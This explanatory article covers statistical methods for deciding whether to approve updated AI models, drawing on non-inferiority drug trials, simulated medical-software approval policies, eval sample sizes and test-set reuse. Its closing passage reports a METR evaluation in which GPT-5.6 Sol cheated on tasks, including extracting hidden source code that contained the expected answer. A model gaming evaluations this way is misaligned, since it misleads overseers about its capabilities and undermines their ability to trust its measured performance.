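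KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so small steps add up even faster under a KL limit. Ten equal steps in the same direction produce about 100 times the divergence of one. A limit of 0.001 nats per revision, measured from the current version, allows about 0.1 nats from the baseline after ten revisions. If the steps went in unrelated directions, the total would be nearer 0.01 nats.

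A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If good revisions raise the score from 80 to 90, a candidate that scores 78 still passes against the baseline, even though the score drops 12 points in one update.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians faced this problem before software developers did. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, call placebo-controlled trials the ideal way to evaluate a treatment, partly because they need the fewest patients to detect an effect. But once an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo can be unethical. Researchers then compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. Fleming (2008) writes in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that such a trial can give reliable evidence if the existing drug has a substantial effect that earlier trials measured precisely.

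A problem arises when a drug that passed in this way becomes the comparison for the next trial. Drug B may be slightly worse than drug A, and drug C slightly worse than drug B, yet nobody has compared C with A or with a placebo. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep, a term Feng and colleagues take from Fleming.

The usual margins allow a lot of degradation over successive comparisons. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that drug regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. If three drugs in a row each kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original effect. The study examined registered and published trials and concluded that the choice of margin does not protect against degradation on average.

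It is less clear how often bio-creep happens in practice. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of drug trials and found it rare, except when the existing drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. For example, if bacteria are becoming resistant to an antibiotic, a new drug can match it and still be nearly useless. They also varied how good the new drugs were, which matters because treatments can only get worse over a series of trials if someone keeps proposing slightly worse ones.

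*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which hides the difference between the drugs. The same could happen in an A/B test of a chatbot. If 10% of the conversations in each group go to the wrong version, the measured difference shrinks to 80% of the true one, so a true loss of 2.5 points would be measured as 2 points.

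Two remedies from medicine carry over easily. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the comparison drug. For a deployed model, that means keeping V0 in the comparison. To find the shortest effective course of treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* puts all the durations into one trial, rather than testing ever shorter ones, each against the last to pass. Similarly, a developer can run V0, Vt and C through the same tests at the same time.

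### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues asked whether bio-creep would occur when a company updates medical software under an automatic approval policy. They thought the danger was greater than with drugs, because a company can change software quickly and cheaply. They assumed the company could adapt its proposals to all earlier data and decisions.

The simulated software sorts patients into those with and without a disease. Its performance is measured by sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). To pass the usual acceptability test, a candidate must be within the margin on both measures and better on at least one. The margin is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. In each period, the company proposes a candidate, the policy decides what to approve, and a new batch of patient data arrives. A candidate is tested only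 on data collected after its proposal, because it may have been trained on any earlier data.

Four of the six policies are simple:

- "Approve all" puts every candidate into use.
- "Never change" keeps the original version.
- "Last approved" tests each candidate against the current version, with a false acceptance rate of 5%.
- "Original" tests each candidate against V0, also at 5%.

The other two policies require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They differ only in how they limit mistakes.

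When a candidate is compared with every approved version, its score on each measure must be within a set margin of the best score any of them reached. Suppose V0 scored 80 on sensitivity and 80 on specificity, and V1 scored 86 and 78. With a margin of 5, the next candidate needs at least 81 on sensitivity and 75 on specificity, and it must also beat each earlier version on at least one measure. Apart from errors in testing, no approved version can then be more than 5 points below the best earlier score on either measure. This prevents both the slow decline that is possible when candidates are compared only with the last approved version and the sudden drop that is possible when they are compared only with the original.

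Feng and colleagues keep the many comparisons from multiplying the chances of a mistake by testing against the oldest version first, moving on only if the candidate passes, and stopping at the first failure. Statisticians call this gatekeeping. Suppose a candidate is truly acceptable compared with V0 and V1 but not V2. It can be wrongly approved only if it passes the comparison with V2, which happens at most 1% of the time if each comparison has a 1% false acceptance rate. Later comparisons can only give it more chances to fail.

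### Spending and earning an error allowance

Gatekeeping controls the risk for one candidate, but it doesn't stop mistakes from accumulating over many candidates.

The first error-controlled policy, which the paper calls aACP-BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. In the simulations, the window was 15 periods and the limit was 0.2. Each candidate's test uses part of that allowance until the test leaves the window. If the company proposes one candidate per period and spreads the allowance evenly, each test has a false acceptance rate of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simple policies. Under stricter tests, candidates need more data or larger improvements to be approved.

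The length of the window is a compromise. With an infinite window, the policy would use up its allowance and never regain any, so it would eventually be able to approve almost nothing. A window of a single period would not account for earlier risks, so mistakes could accumulate.

The second error-controlled policy, aACP-BABR, also earns allowance by finding real improvements. The paper calls a version a benchmark if the policy has already approved it and tests show it to be superior to the previous benchmark. The limit on bad approvals then becomes roughly

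0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks in the window)

With two new benchmarks in the last 15 periods, the policy allows 0.6 expected bad approvals instead of 0.2, so a company that keeps producing better models gets faster decisions.

Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks because a company could easily inflate a count of approvals. For example, if one model scores 85 and 80 and another scores 84 and 81, each is acceptable compared with the other under a 5-point margin. A company could alternate between them indefinitely, collecting approvals without improving anything, but neither would count as a benchmark over the other.

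### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, and the table gives the average specificity. For the two simulations in which candidates could get worse, this is the specificity of the final version. For the two in which candidates generally improved, it is the average over the whole run, because nearly all policies that allowed updates ended at about the same level.

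| Policy | Gradual decline (final) | Rise and fall (final) | Growing data (run average) | Large improvements (run average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | not reported | 0.712 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Last approved | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Original | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| All approved, fixed allowance | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| All approved, growing allowance | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.757 |
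| Never change | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |

Feng and colleagues designed the gradual decline to produce bio-creep. Over 200 periods, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than its predecessor on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each candidate is acceptable compared with its predecessor because it is within the 5-point margin on one measure and better on the other. But after two revisions, both measures are 1.25 points below where they started. The second revision would fail against V0 because it isn't better on either measure.

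The "Last approved" policy accepted nearly nine revisions per run on average and lost about 7 points on both measures. The policies that compared candidates with all approved versions accepted about one revision per run and lost 1 point or less. The "Original" policy did almost as well because it compared candidates with V0, which was the best version throughout.

In the rise-and-fall simulation, candidates improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. "Original" did badly. Once the model had risen well above V0, almost any candidate passed, so the policy accepted about 42 revisions over 100 periods and the model got worse whenever the candidates did. It finished at 0.749, compared with 0.799 for the error-controlled policies. "Last approved" did best, at 0.801. The two measures had nearly identical results, so they probably rose and fell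 together, and a declining candidate could not offset a loss on one with a gain on the other. "Last approved" protects poorly against revisions that trade one quality for another, but much better against revisions that are simply worse.

This also helps to reconcile the study with Everson-Stewart and Emerson's finding that bio-creep is rare. In the gradual decline, the simulated company proposed exactly the kind of trade that exploits the policy, 200 times in a row. The simulation shows that "last approved" can fail badly, but not how often real developers would make such proposals.

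The error counts are also rough because there were only 50 runs. In the gradual decline, the error-controlled policies made no bad approvals, and "original" made 0.06 on average, which could be three in total. Zero in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Still, the error-controlled policies averaged at most 0.04 bad approvals in any of the four simulations in the table, well below their allowance of 0.2.

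### What caution cost

The error-controlled policies delayed improvements in the growing-data simulation, where the company retrained the same model on more and more patients over 40 periods. All the policies that allowed updates ended with specificity of at least 0.954. Averaged over the run, however, specificity was 0.928 under "approve all" and 0.858 under the error-controlled policies. The gap in sensitivity was larger, at 0.922 against 0.825. Patients seen before there was enough evidence to approve an update under the error-controlled policies got a worse test than they could have had. But "approve all" led to nearly four bad approvals in its worst 15-period window.

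The cautious policies could catch up in that simulation because the model's improvement eventually became large enough to prove. Feng and colleagues tried to prevent this in the large-improvements simulation by making each candidate 4% better on both measures than the version in use, so a company couldn't build up a larger improvement while it waited. Over 20 periods, the fixed-allowance policy averaged 0.753, "last approved" 0.770 and "approve all" 0.790.

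The paper gives two accounts of how that simulation ended. According to the text of the 2019 preprint, the final models under the growing-allowance policy and under "last approved" differed by 4% on average, but in the preprint's table both finish at 0.802. The journal version that Feng and colleagues published in 2021 repeats the 4% figure and moves the tables to a supplement, so the article itself doesn't resolve the contradiction. The table looks internally consistent. All five policies that allowed updates ended between 0.801 and 0.803, even though some accepted 3 revisions and others 18, which suggests that the simulated models had reached a ceiling. If so, the final scores can't show how much performance the more cautious policies gave up, and the run averages are better evidence.

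How much a developer loses by making strict comparisons depends mostly on how good its candidates usually are. They mainly delay benefits if nearly all candidates are improvements, but if many are trade-offs or mistakes, strict comparisons prevent losses that would otherwise last for years. Feng and colleagues recommend simulating the likely rate of improvement before choosing the window, the margin and the amount of data per period.

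### When a version may become the new baseline

A developer can't keep V0 forever, but replacing it with any version that passed would bring back bio-creep. The paper's benchmark rule would allow a replacement only if it has been approved as a current version and is superior to the previous benchmark. Superior means no worse on any measure, with a margin of zero, and better on at least one.

The margin is zero because small allowed losses can add up over successive comparisons. If each version may be up to 2 points worse than the one before, C could be 4 points worse than A after two revisions. But if B is at least as good as A on every measure, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A developer can therefore use each proven improvement as the next baseline without going back to the first one, as long as the tests are right and the ranking of the versions stays the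 same.

A version that is merely no worse can still go into use. Suppose V0 scores 80, a cheaper model scores 79, and the margin is 2. The developer may serve the cheaper model to everyone, but the next candidate is still compared with V0, so it must score at least 78, not 77. The simulations allowed twice as long to show that a candidate was superior as to approve it, since showing superiority usually takes more data.

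Trial methodologists reason similarly. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that a non-inferiority comparison makes sense only if there is already good evidence for the standard treatment, and that a new treatment can become the standard through superiority trials. Some regulators also keep the reference version fixed between full reviews. China's regulator compares a medical device retrained on new data with its last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

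Even so, Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can run indefinitely, because strict error control over an unlimited period would block too many good updates. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that the company use an automatic policy in between. For a deployed model, that analysis would be the natural time to declare a new V0.

### When the ranking of versions changes

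All these comparisons assume that the version that is better today will still be better tomorrow. Feng and colleagues tested that assumption with scores that rose and fell in regular cycles. Every candidate was worse on average than the version in use.

In one case, the scores of all versions rose and fell together, so the ranking never changed. The fixed-allowance policy made only 0.02 bad approvals. This case is also another reason to rerun old versions instead of relying on their recorded scores. The original version averaged 0.712 over the run but scored 0.651 at the end, only because of where the cycle stood, so an identical model tested that day would have looked 6 points worse than the original's average.

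In the other case, the cycles were out of step, so an inferior candidate temporarily outperformed the current version. The policy accepted 0.82 revisions per run when it should have accepted none. Specificity averaged 0.687, compared with 0.711 for a model that never changed. By the end of the simulation, the gap was much larger, 0.632 against 0.772, though its size depends partly on when the simulation stopped. The paper reports no error rate for this case because whether an approval looks good or bad can change from month to month.

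A chatbot could have this problem if its use varies with the time of year. A version that is better at homework but worse at tax questions might score higher than its comparator in October and lower in April. Feng and colleagues advise developers to keep scoring old versions and rejected candidates, and to check that their scores, or at least their ranking, stay stable over time. This requires keeping more than V0 and Vt in working order.

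### Learning which policy to trust

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) tries to avoid relying on a stable ranking. Its method allows the model to abstain, for example by leaving the decision to a doctor, at a fixed cost. A candidate is eligible only if its error rate, allowing for uncertainty in the data, is no higher than the cost of abstaining plus a small margin. Candidates are therefore compared with a fixed level of performance instead of an earlier version, so successive approvals can't gradually lower the standard.

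A fixed level alone would still let the software drop from a very good version to a barely adequate one. So Feng runs several approval strategies side by side and shifts weight towards those that have recently done well. They include approving everything, repeated statistical testing and always abstaining. After each period,

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × average loss)

where λ sets how fast the method learns. In the simulations λ averaged 1.6. If two strategies start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the better one has about 1.4 times the weight of the other after one period and about 5 times after five.

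Feng tested this in four simulated settings, with 50 periods and only 75 labelled cases per period. No fixed strategy did best in all of them. Repeated testing worked well when the population was stable but poorly when it shifted right after each approval. A version of the method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings.

Feng also used two real datasets. One contained ten years of intensive-care records, from which the software predicted deaths in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Average loss was 0.075 with quarterly retraining and automatic approval, and about 0.08 with either repeated testing or the learning method. The data probably understate the drift, because the hospital had shifted dates at random within a year to protect patients' privacy. The other dataset contained Yelp reviews, and the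 software predicted star ratings from the text. A model trained on reviews from January 2008 was wrong by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 at the end of the ten-year period. Repeated testing did best on this dataset, and the learning method did almost as well.

The results on both datasets are evidence against never changing the model. On the hospital data, approving every update even gave the lowest loss, though Feng considers this too risky to use in practice. The method's guarantee is loose because it only limits average loss over the whole run to the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin, which Feng set at 60% of that loss in the simulations. A good month can also offset a bad one in the average. The guarantee still holds when the population changes, provided the changes are not too abrupt. Hypothesis tests cannot offer this because they control errors over time only if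 the data stay stationary, as the published version, *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, points out.

### What carries over to language models

Feng and colleagues worked with simulated clinical classifiers that had two measures and a known right answer for every patient. They excluded software whose output changes what happens to the patient, whereas a chatbot's advice often changes what its user does next. Replying to other statisticians in *Rejoinder to Discussions*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed that their policies would need substantial extensions before anyone could tell whether they were safe to use in practice.

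The basic arithmetic carries over because it doesn't depend on the type of model. For example, the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna passes on factual accuracy when compared with the August model. If it must be compared with all approved versions, it passes only if it is also within the margin of the more accurate 7 October version.

The acceptability test scales badly to hundreds of measures. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the current version on 100 measures and has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it will pass all of them only 0.6% of the time. With two measures, it would pass both 90% of the time. Real measures overlap, which improves the odds, but a developer who requires a pass on every measure will still reject most good candidates or need much larger tests. To give an equally good candidate a 95% chance of passing all 100, each test has to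 be about 2.25 times as large. With a 2-point margin and 12% of answers changing between right and wrong, that is roughly 7,300 questions per measure instead of 3,200.

Adding more measures doesn't increase the risk of false acceptance in the same way, because a candidate that is truly unacceptable on one measure still has to pass the test on that measure.

The requirement to be better on at least one measure has the opposite problem, because with many measures almost any candidate can meet it. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, a candidate that is no better on any measure will appear better on at least one 99.4% of the time. Nearly every real revision also improves something, however trivial. A revision that gains a little on 1 measure and loses 1 point on each of the other 99 is acceptable compared with its predecessor, which leaves much more room for creep than with two measures.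 The developer can make the requirement more meaningful by naming in advance the measure that the revision is supposed to improve.

The benchmark rule becomes too strict to use with hundreds of measures, because hardly any language model will prove to be at least as good as its predecessor on all of them with no margin. GPT-6 Luna's drop on emotional reliance alone would have kept it from becoming a benchmark. A workable compromise would be to choose a short list of primary measures, require proven improvement on at least one and no loss on the other primary measures, and allow small margins on the secondary measures. Those margins would need to be measured from the best earlier version, or each new baseline would let scores on the secondary measures fall a little further. Neither Feng's work nor the drug-trial literature tests such a rule on language models.

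Different measures can also have different references. For resistance to misuse, a developer might compare each candidate with the best score of any approved version, because losing protection that users already had is hard to justify. For answer length or tone, where no direction is simply better, distance from V0 makes more sense than comparison with the best score. Feng's fixed level of performance suits obligations that don't depend on earlier versions, such as a maximum rate of dangerous medical advice. A fixed penalty for abstaining is harder to transfer, since declining to suggest a recipe does far less harm than declining to answer someone in crisis.

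The developer needs to compare a candidate only with V0 and the versions that scored highest on some measure. There may be only a few of these, whereas comparing with every approved version could become expensive if a company revises its model every few weeks. Recorded scores are a poor substitute for retesting these versions. The highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance, so a candidate measured against it would have to beat a level that no earlier version really reached.

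## Deciding when evaluations are noisy, costly or biased

Suppose a developer runs C and Vt on the same 500 questions, and C scores 1 point lower, within the margin of 2 points. If only one version is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the 90% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.3. The true loss may therefore be well outside the margin, or C may be better than Vt.

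Whether the developer accepts C depends on where the burden of proof lies. The table gives the chance that C passes this 500-question test under three rules. In these rules, to "show" something means to show it with an error rate of 5%.

| Rule | C equal to Vt | C 2 points worse | C 4 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: accept only if the data show that the loss is within the margin (measured change above +0.3) | 41% | 5% | 0.1% |
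| Face value: accept if the measured loss is within the margin (above −2) | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| Lenient: accept unless the data show that the loss exceeds the margin (above −4.3) | 99.9% | 95% | 59% |

A measured loss of 1 point fails the strict rule and passes the other two. OpenAI calls two versions comparable when it finds no significant difference, which, like the lenient rule, puts the burden of proof on showing a difference.

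### How many questions are enough

The developer can work out in advance how large a test needs to be. Let δ be the margin and SE the standard error of the measured difference. To accept a candidate that is exactly δ worse only 5% of the time, the developer sets the passing mark 1.645 standard errors above −δ. To accept an equally good candidate 80% of the time, the passing mark has to be 0.842 standard errors below zero. Both conditions hold if δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE. Since SE = √(v/n), where n is the number of questions and v is the variance of the difference on one question,

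n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · v / δ² ≈ 6.18 · v / δ²

At 80% accuracy, a right-or-wrong verdict has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the developer gives each version its own set of questions, the variances add up to v = 0.32, and testing against a 2-point margin (δ = 0.02) takes about 4,900 questions per version. If both versions answer the same questions, each question counts as +1 or −1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match, so v is the share of verdicts that differ. If 10% differ, about 1,550 shared questions are enough. If an expert charges $20 to grade each answer, sharing the questions cuts the bill from about $196,000 to $62,000.

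Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison wherever two models can take the same test. In one of his examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Some well-known tests are much smaller. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. If 10% of verdicts differ, the smallest margin it can support at the error rates above is about 6 points.

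The assumed figure of 10% may be too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that v is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that makes v about 0.16, and the 2-point margin then requires about 2,500 shared questions. A candidate trained from Vt may agree with it more often than two unrelated models would, so the developer should estimate v from a small trial run before choosing the size of the test.

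The same approach works when V0, Vt and C are all evaluated on the same test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis from two models to any number and applies the method to six models and 1,497 questions.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Some disagreements between C and Vt come only from the randomness of sampled answers, which Wang calls prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another equally good set would have given somewhat different scores. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

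On most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger of the two, so averaging helped a lot. For models that solve about half of HumanEval, a comparison without pairing or averaging needs a gap of 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right answers, so the pattern may not hold for measures such as tone.

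Averaging several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed, but not the total number of answers. Suppose prediction noise accounts for 0.08 of the variance of 0.10 and data noise for the other 0.02. With four answers per question, v falls to 0.02 + 0.08/4 = 0.04, and the test needs about 620 questions instead of 1,550. Each version must then produce about 2,500 answers instead of 1,550. This is a good choice if questions are hard to write and a computer can grade the answers, but a poor one if experts grade every answer by hand.

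Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. At a lower temperature, a model that was 60% likely to answer one question correctly and 40% likely to answer another may always get the first right and the second wrong. In his example, the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove triples. The developer would also be testing the model at a setting that users don't get. Running the whole test several times and using the spread of the scores as the error bar measures prediction noise but not data noise, because the questions never change.

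The sample-size formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's DROP score, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems translated into ten languages, the same correction nearly doubled the standard error.

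Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. With such figures, a test meant to accept 5% of unacceptable candidates will accept between 16% and 26% of those at the edge of the margin. The paper's own method includes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. Any difference must be noise, so if the test often detects one, the error bars are too narrow.

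### Setting the burden of proof

In their study of approval policies for medical software, Feng and colleagues assume that an update is unacceptable unless the data refute that hypothesis. When data are scarce, the starting hypothesis nearly decides the outcome. With 100 questions instead of 500, the standard error in the opening example rises to 3.2 points. A candidate as good as Vt then passes the strict rule only 16% of the time, because it has to score at least 3.2 points higher by luck. Under the lenient rule, a candidate that is 4 points worse passes 84% of the time.

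The choice between these rules should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 90 out of 100 candidates are as good as Vt and 10 are 2 points worse, and the developer tests each one on 500 questions. On average, the strict rule accepts 0.5 bad candidates and rejects 53 good ones, while taking the scores at face value accepts 5 bad candidates and rejects 7 good ones. The strict rule prevents 4.5 false acceptances but adds 46 false rejections, so it is worth using if one false acceptance does more than about ten times as much harm as one false rejection.

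More generally, accepting C is the cheaper choice if

probability that C is unacceptable < R / (A + R)

where A is the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. If A is 19 times R, the limit is 5%. If A is only 3 times R, it is 25%, and the developer can tolerate a weaker test. With a false acceptance rate of 25% and the same 80% power, the 2-point margin takes about 575 shared questions instead of 1,550. The error rate of a test is not the same thing as the probability that a particular candidate is bad, which also depends on how many bad candidates the developer tends to produce. A record of past candidates helps in estimating it.

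The harm from a false acceptance depends on how many people use C before someone notices the fault, how badly it affects them, and how quickly the developer can roll it back. A false rejection leaves known faults in place, as rejecting OpenAI's October 2025 update for people in distress would have. So the 5% convention isn't automatically the safe choice. If Vt has a serious known fault and C seems to fix it, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on keeping Vt, at least for that measure.

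### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned the strict rule into a complete procedure for reinforcement learning in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). In the terms used here, it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable score, ρ, and the highest acceptable chance of error, δ (an error rate here, not the margin). To protect users of the current version, ρ can be Vt's score minus the margin.
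2. The developer splits the available records into a training part and a test part.
3. An algorithm searches the training part for a candidate that looks good and seems likely to pass.
4. On the test part, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound for the candidate's score. The chance that this bound is higher than the true score is at most δ.
5. If the bound is at least ρ, the candidate replaces Vt. If not, the algorithm returns no candidate and Vt stays in use.

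Suppose Vt scores 80, ρ is 78, δ is 5%, and C scores 79.5 on the test part. If the standard error is 1.4 points, the lower bound is 79.5 − 1.645 × 1.4 = 77.2, which is below ρ, so the developer keeps Vt. If a larger test gives C the same score but reduces the standard error to 0.8, the bound is 78.2, which is above ρ, so the developer deploys C.

Thomas and colleagues wanted to do this without letting the candidate act, because trying out a bad policy can be expensive or dangerous. A companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), computes the lower bound from records of what older policies did. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old ones did. Suppose Vt gives short replies 80% of the time, with an average score of 0.5, and detailed replies 20% of the time, with an average score of 0.9. If C would give detailed replies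 60% of the time, each recorded detailed reply counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each short one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The weighted average, which estimates C's score, is 0.74, compared with 0.58 for Vt.

The weights become unmanageable for long answers because they multiply across tokens. If C makes every token of a 500-token reply 1% more likely, that reply gets a weight of about 145. A few records can then dominate the estimate, and the lower bound drops so far that almost nothing passes. For a chatbot, generating new answers from C on stored prompts and grading those is usually better. Steps 4 and 5 stay the same.

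The procedure can be repeated with new data, but the chances of error add up. The original paper put the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. For ten rounds at δ = 5%, the limit is 50%, not 10%. Thomas notes that the true figure may be lower, but the rounds share training data, so nobody had shown that the usual calculation for independent tests (which gives 40%) applies. To limit the total risk over ten rounds to 5%, a developer can run each at 0.5%.

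### Choosing the best of several candidates

Developers often test several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, but that score is likely to be partly luck. If ten candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner scores on average about 1.5 standard errors above its true value. With 100 candidates, it scores about 2.5 above. Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that, in the worst case, any method of estimating the best score has an error that grows with √(log k / n), where k is the number of candidates and n is the size of the test. This holds even if the developer chose all the candidates before testing any of them.

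When the candidates answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all their scores without favouring any of them, so only the errors particular to each candidate affect the comparison. With 500 questions and 10% of verdicts differing between any two candidates, these errors are about 1 point each, so the best of ten equal candidates looks 1.5 points better than the rest. If all ten are exactly 2 points worse than Vt, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test can be as high as 40%.

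The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and decide whether to accept it on another. Luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score is not inflated. The alternative is to require stronger evidence for every candidate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs all the pairwise comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report, and corrects for their number. If a developer with ten candidates lowers the error rate of each test from 5% to 0.5%, the number of questions needed rises from 1,550 to about 2,900. A fresh test takes 1,550 new questions, but only the winner and Vt have to be run on them.

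Selecting the small adjustments that test well also inflates their apparent value. OpenAI, as described earlier, tests many changes to its training separately and then combines them. Suppose a developer tests ten adjustments that have no effect, each on 500 questions with a standard error of 1.4 points. About five will seem to help, and their measured gains will add up to 5.6 points on average. Combining those five will produce no real gain, even if the changes don't interfere with each other.

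### Reusing a test set

A test set becomes less reliable as it is reused. Once a developer has seen a candidate's score, that score may influence the next candidate, and the test questions are no longer independent of the model.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the extreme case with a competition in which entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits hundreds of random lists of guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, the final entry would score around 57%. On new cases it would be right half the time, because the entrant has learned only the quirks of the test. With k lists and n labels, the illusory gain grows with √(k/n), much faster than the error from picking the best of k lists.

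Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what the entrant can learn:

1. It keeps a record of the best score so far.
2. When a new entry arrives, it compares the entry's score with that record.
3. If the new score is better by at least a set step, it becomes the record, and the entrant sees it in rounded form.
4. Otherwise the entrant sees only the old record again.

The Ladder doesn't report small fluctuations in score, so entrants can't exploit them. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard by 10, but multiplies the theoretical limit on the Ladder's error by only about 1.3. In the practical version, the smallest improvement the Ladder reports is one standard error of the paired difference between the new entry and the previous best.

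On 1,785 entries from a real competition to predict the quality of photographs, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had suffered little from overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest model is clearly better than their last already behave much as they would under the Ladder. The risk of overfitting to a reused test set therefore depends on how developers use the results. The Ladder is also less suited to testing for non-inferiority than for improvement, because it gives no new score to a cheaper model that exactly matches the best so far.

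The reusable holdout, developed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, can answer a wider range of questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a version called Thresholdout. The developer works freely with one dataset, while another, the holdout, stays hidden. For each query, Thresholdout compares the results on both. If they are close, it returns the result from the open dataset, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer has probably overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the holdout result with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers uses up part of a fixed budget, and Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

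These guarantees tend to require very large test sets. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) sought a method that would work with the few hundred patients a medical developer might have. They tell the developer only whether each update passed, but even pass-or-fail answers leak information. In one simulation, the original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, building on whichever ones passed. With a 10% error rate per test and no correction for repeated testing, at least one inferior change passed in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

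A standard correction prevents this but is very strict. The developer's next step can depend on whether the last update passed, so a series of 15 tests could follow many paths, with 32,767 possible tests among them. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among these leaves 0.0003% for each. Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover much of the lost power by passing a successful update's allowance on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions of a model. They recover the most when the developer writes down a retraining plan in advance, since test results can't have had much influence on updates that stay close to the plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the standard correction approved an average of 2 updates out of up to 15, and the final AUC was 0.75. The method with a written plan approved an average of 5.5, and the final AUC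 was 0.80.

Their earlier study of bio-creep avoided the problem by using only data collected after each proposal. Collecting new data is easier for a hospital, which sees new patients every day, than for a developer whose test questions take experts weeks to write. Such a developer can still keep the questions from the people who train the model and tell them only whether it passed.

### When each measurement is expensive

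METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks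 can measure. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

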